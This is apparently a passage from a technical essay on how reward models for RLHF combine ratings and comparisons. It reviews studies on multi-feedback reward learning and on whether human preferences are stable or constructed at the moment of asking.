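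*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a model called ArmoRM that learns from ratings how good an answer is on each quality, and then from comparisons how much weight to give each quality. In the example, ratings of accuracy and fluency would supply the scores of 3, 1, 2 and 3, and comparisons would supply the weights of 0.7 and 0.3. This division fits the simplest form of contingent weighting, in which people judge the level of each feature the same way in every task. ArmoRM avoids an arbitrary mixture, but only because the developer has decided in advance that the weights from comparisons are the right ones.

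The tests of these methods favour comparisons too. RewardBench checks whether a model gives the preferred answer in a pair a higher score, and Zhang and colleagues measured quality with a larger reward model that was trained on comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found that which reward model won could depend on whether judges rated or compared their answers, so a method that improves these results might not produce answers that people rate more highly.

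### Learning from many kinds of feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of feedback to train simulated robots, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. They trained a separate reward model on each kind, using squared error for ratings and the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons, and averaged the models' predictions. They also tried giving less weight to models whose predictions were less certain.

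Averaging the separate models worked as well as the best single kind of feedback for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. It did no better than the typical single kind for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. Averaging doesn't account for the models' different units, which may be one reason the results were uneven.

Baur and colleagues instead learn one hidden reward and use a separate formula to connect it to each kind of feedback. They compared this with averaging separate models in four tasks, on a scale where 0 means acting at random and 100 means doing as well as a robot trained on the true reward. The averaged models scored between 47 and 94, while the single-reward model scored between 93.5 and 100.

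This is good evidence that a developer should model the units and noise of each kind of feedback rather than average the scores. But in both studies, a computer generated all the feedback from a single true reward. Metz and colleagues, for example, produced ratings by sorting the total reward into ten equal bands, and comparisons by checking which total was larger, leaving out pairs with very similar totals. The simulated feedback could contain random errors, but each feature had the same weight in ratings as in comparisons.

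Baur and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may contain systematic biases and depend on context. If their learner received judgments like those about A and B, it would have to fit one reward to all of them. If it also had to estimate the noise, it might estimate that people's judgments are very noisy, even if each person was perfectly consistent within each method.

Researchers could test the assumption of a single score by having people rate answers one at a time and compare the same answers on another day. They could then fit one model with the same weights for both tasks and another with separate weights, letting units and noise differ between tasks in both models. If the model with separate weights predicted new judgments clearly better, the ratings and comparisons wouldn't share one score.

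### What if there is no score to recover?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether people always have a preference for the reward model to learn. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a language model with human judgments in this way. They draw on the 1971 reversals and on Slovic's argument that people construct preferences when asked, and they distinguish four kinds of response:

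- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to say something.
- A constructed preference is the kind that Slovic describes.
- A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a careless reading.
- A genuine preference is fairly stable and reflects what the person values.

People sometimes give very different ratings to the same or similar material in PRISM and PluriHarms, two collections of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, some people rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once, and their ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, ratings of similar requests differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request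 for much the same thing.

The researchers classified 44 PRISM cases with identical wording as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. They report that all the inconsistent ratings of generic messages were non-attitudes. However, they used a message's content to distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, so this result follows partly from their method.

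Ghafouri and colleagues' most important result for reward models is that the more consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. For 18.6 percent of requests, leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. They conclude that inconsistency isn't just random noise that averages out.

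The limits of the scale could also partly explain the link between consistency and high ratings. If someone rates almost every harmful request between 90 and 100, her own ratings can't differ by 15 points, while those of someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Filtering out inconsistent raters might also remove people who sincerely see less harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

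All of these judgments were ratings, so the study doesn't show that people prefer different answers when they rate than when they compare. But it suggests that non-attitudes and constructed preferences cause different problems for a reward model. Suppose 30 percent of judges choose at random and the rest choose A over B 80 percent of the time. A then wins 71 percent of comparisons. The random choices reduce its Bradley-Terry lead from 1.39 to 0.90, but A still gets the higher score.

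If people construct their preferences differently depending on how they are asked, their answers can be consistent within each method and still conflict between methods. A reward model trained on comparisons would then predict which answer people choose side by side, and one trained on ratings would predict how they rate an answer alone. Both could be accurate without measuring a preference that exists apart from the question. A model trained on an equal mixture would use weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which match neither the comparisons nor the ratings.

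Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a more elaborate noise model could handle all this. They reply that the four kinds of response need different treatment, since a constructed preference is some evidence of what mattered to a person in that context, while an answer with no preference behind it is not evidence of her values at all. Their argument is strongest for contested topics such as harm and political neutrality. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

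A cautious developer could keep separate scores for ratings and comparisons, and train the language model to favour one answer over another only when both scores agree. In the example, this would leave 12 percent of pairs undecided, including A and B. The developer could also show judges the pairs on which their rating and their choice conflict, and ask which judgment they stand by and why. This would be closer to Slovic's idea of helping people build a defensible preference, although how the developer presents the conflict could also influence the result.
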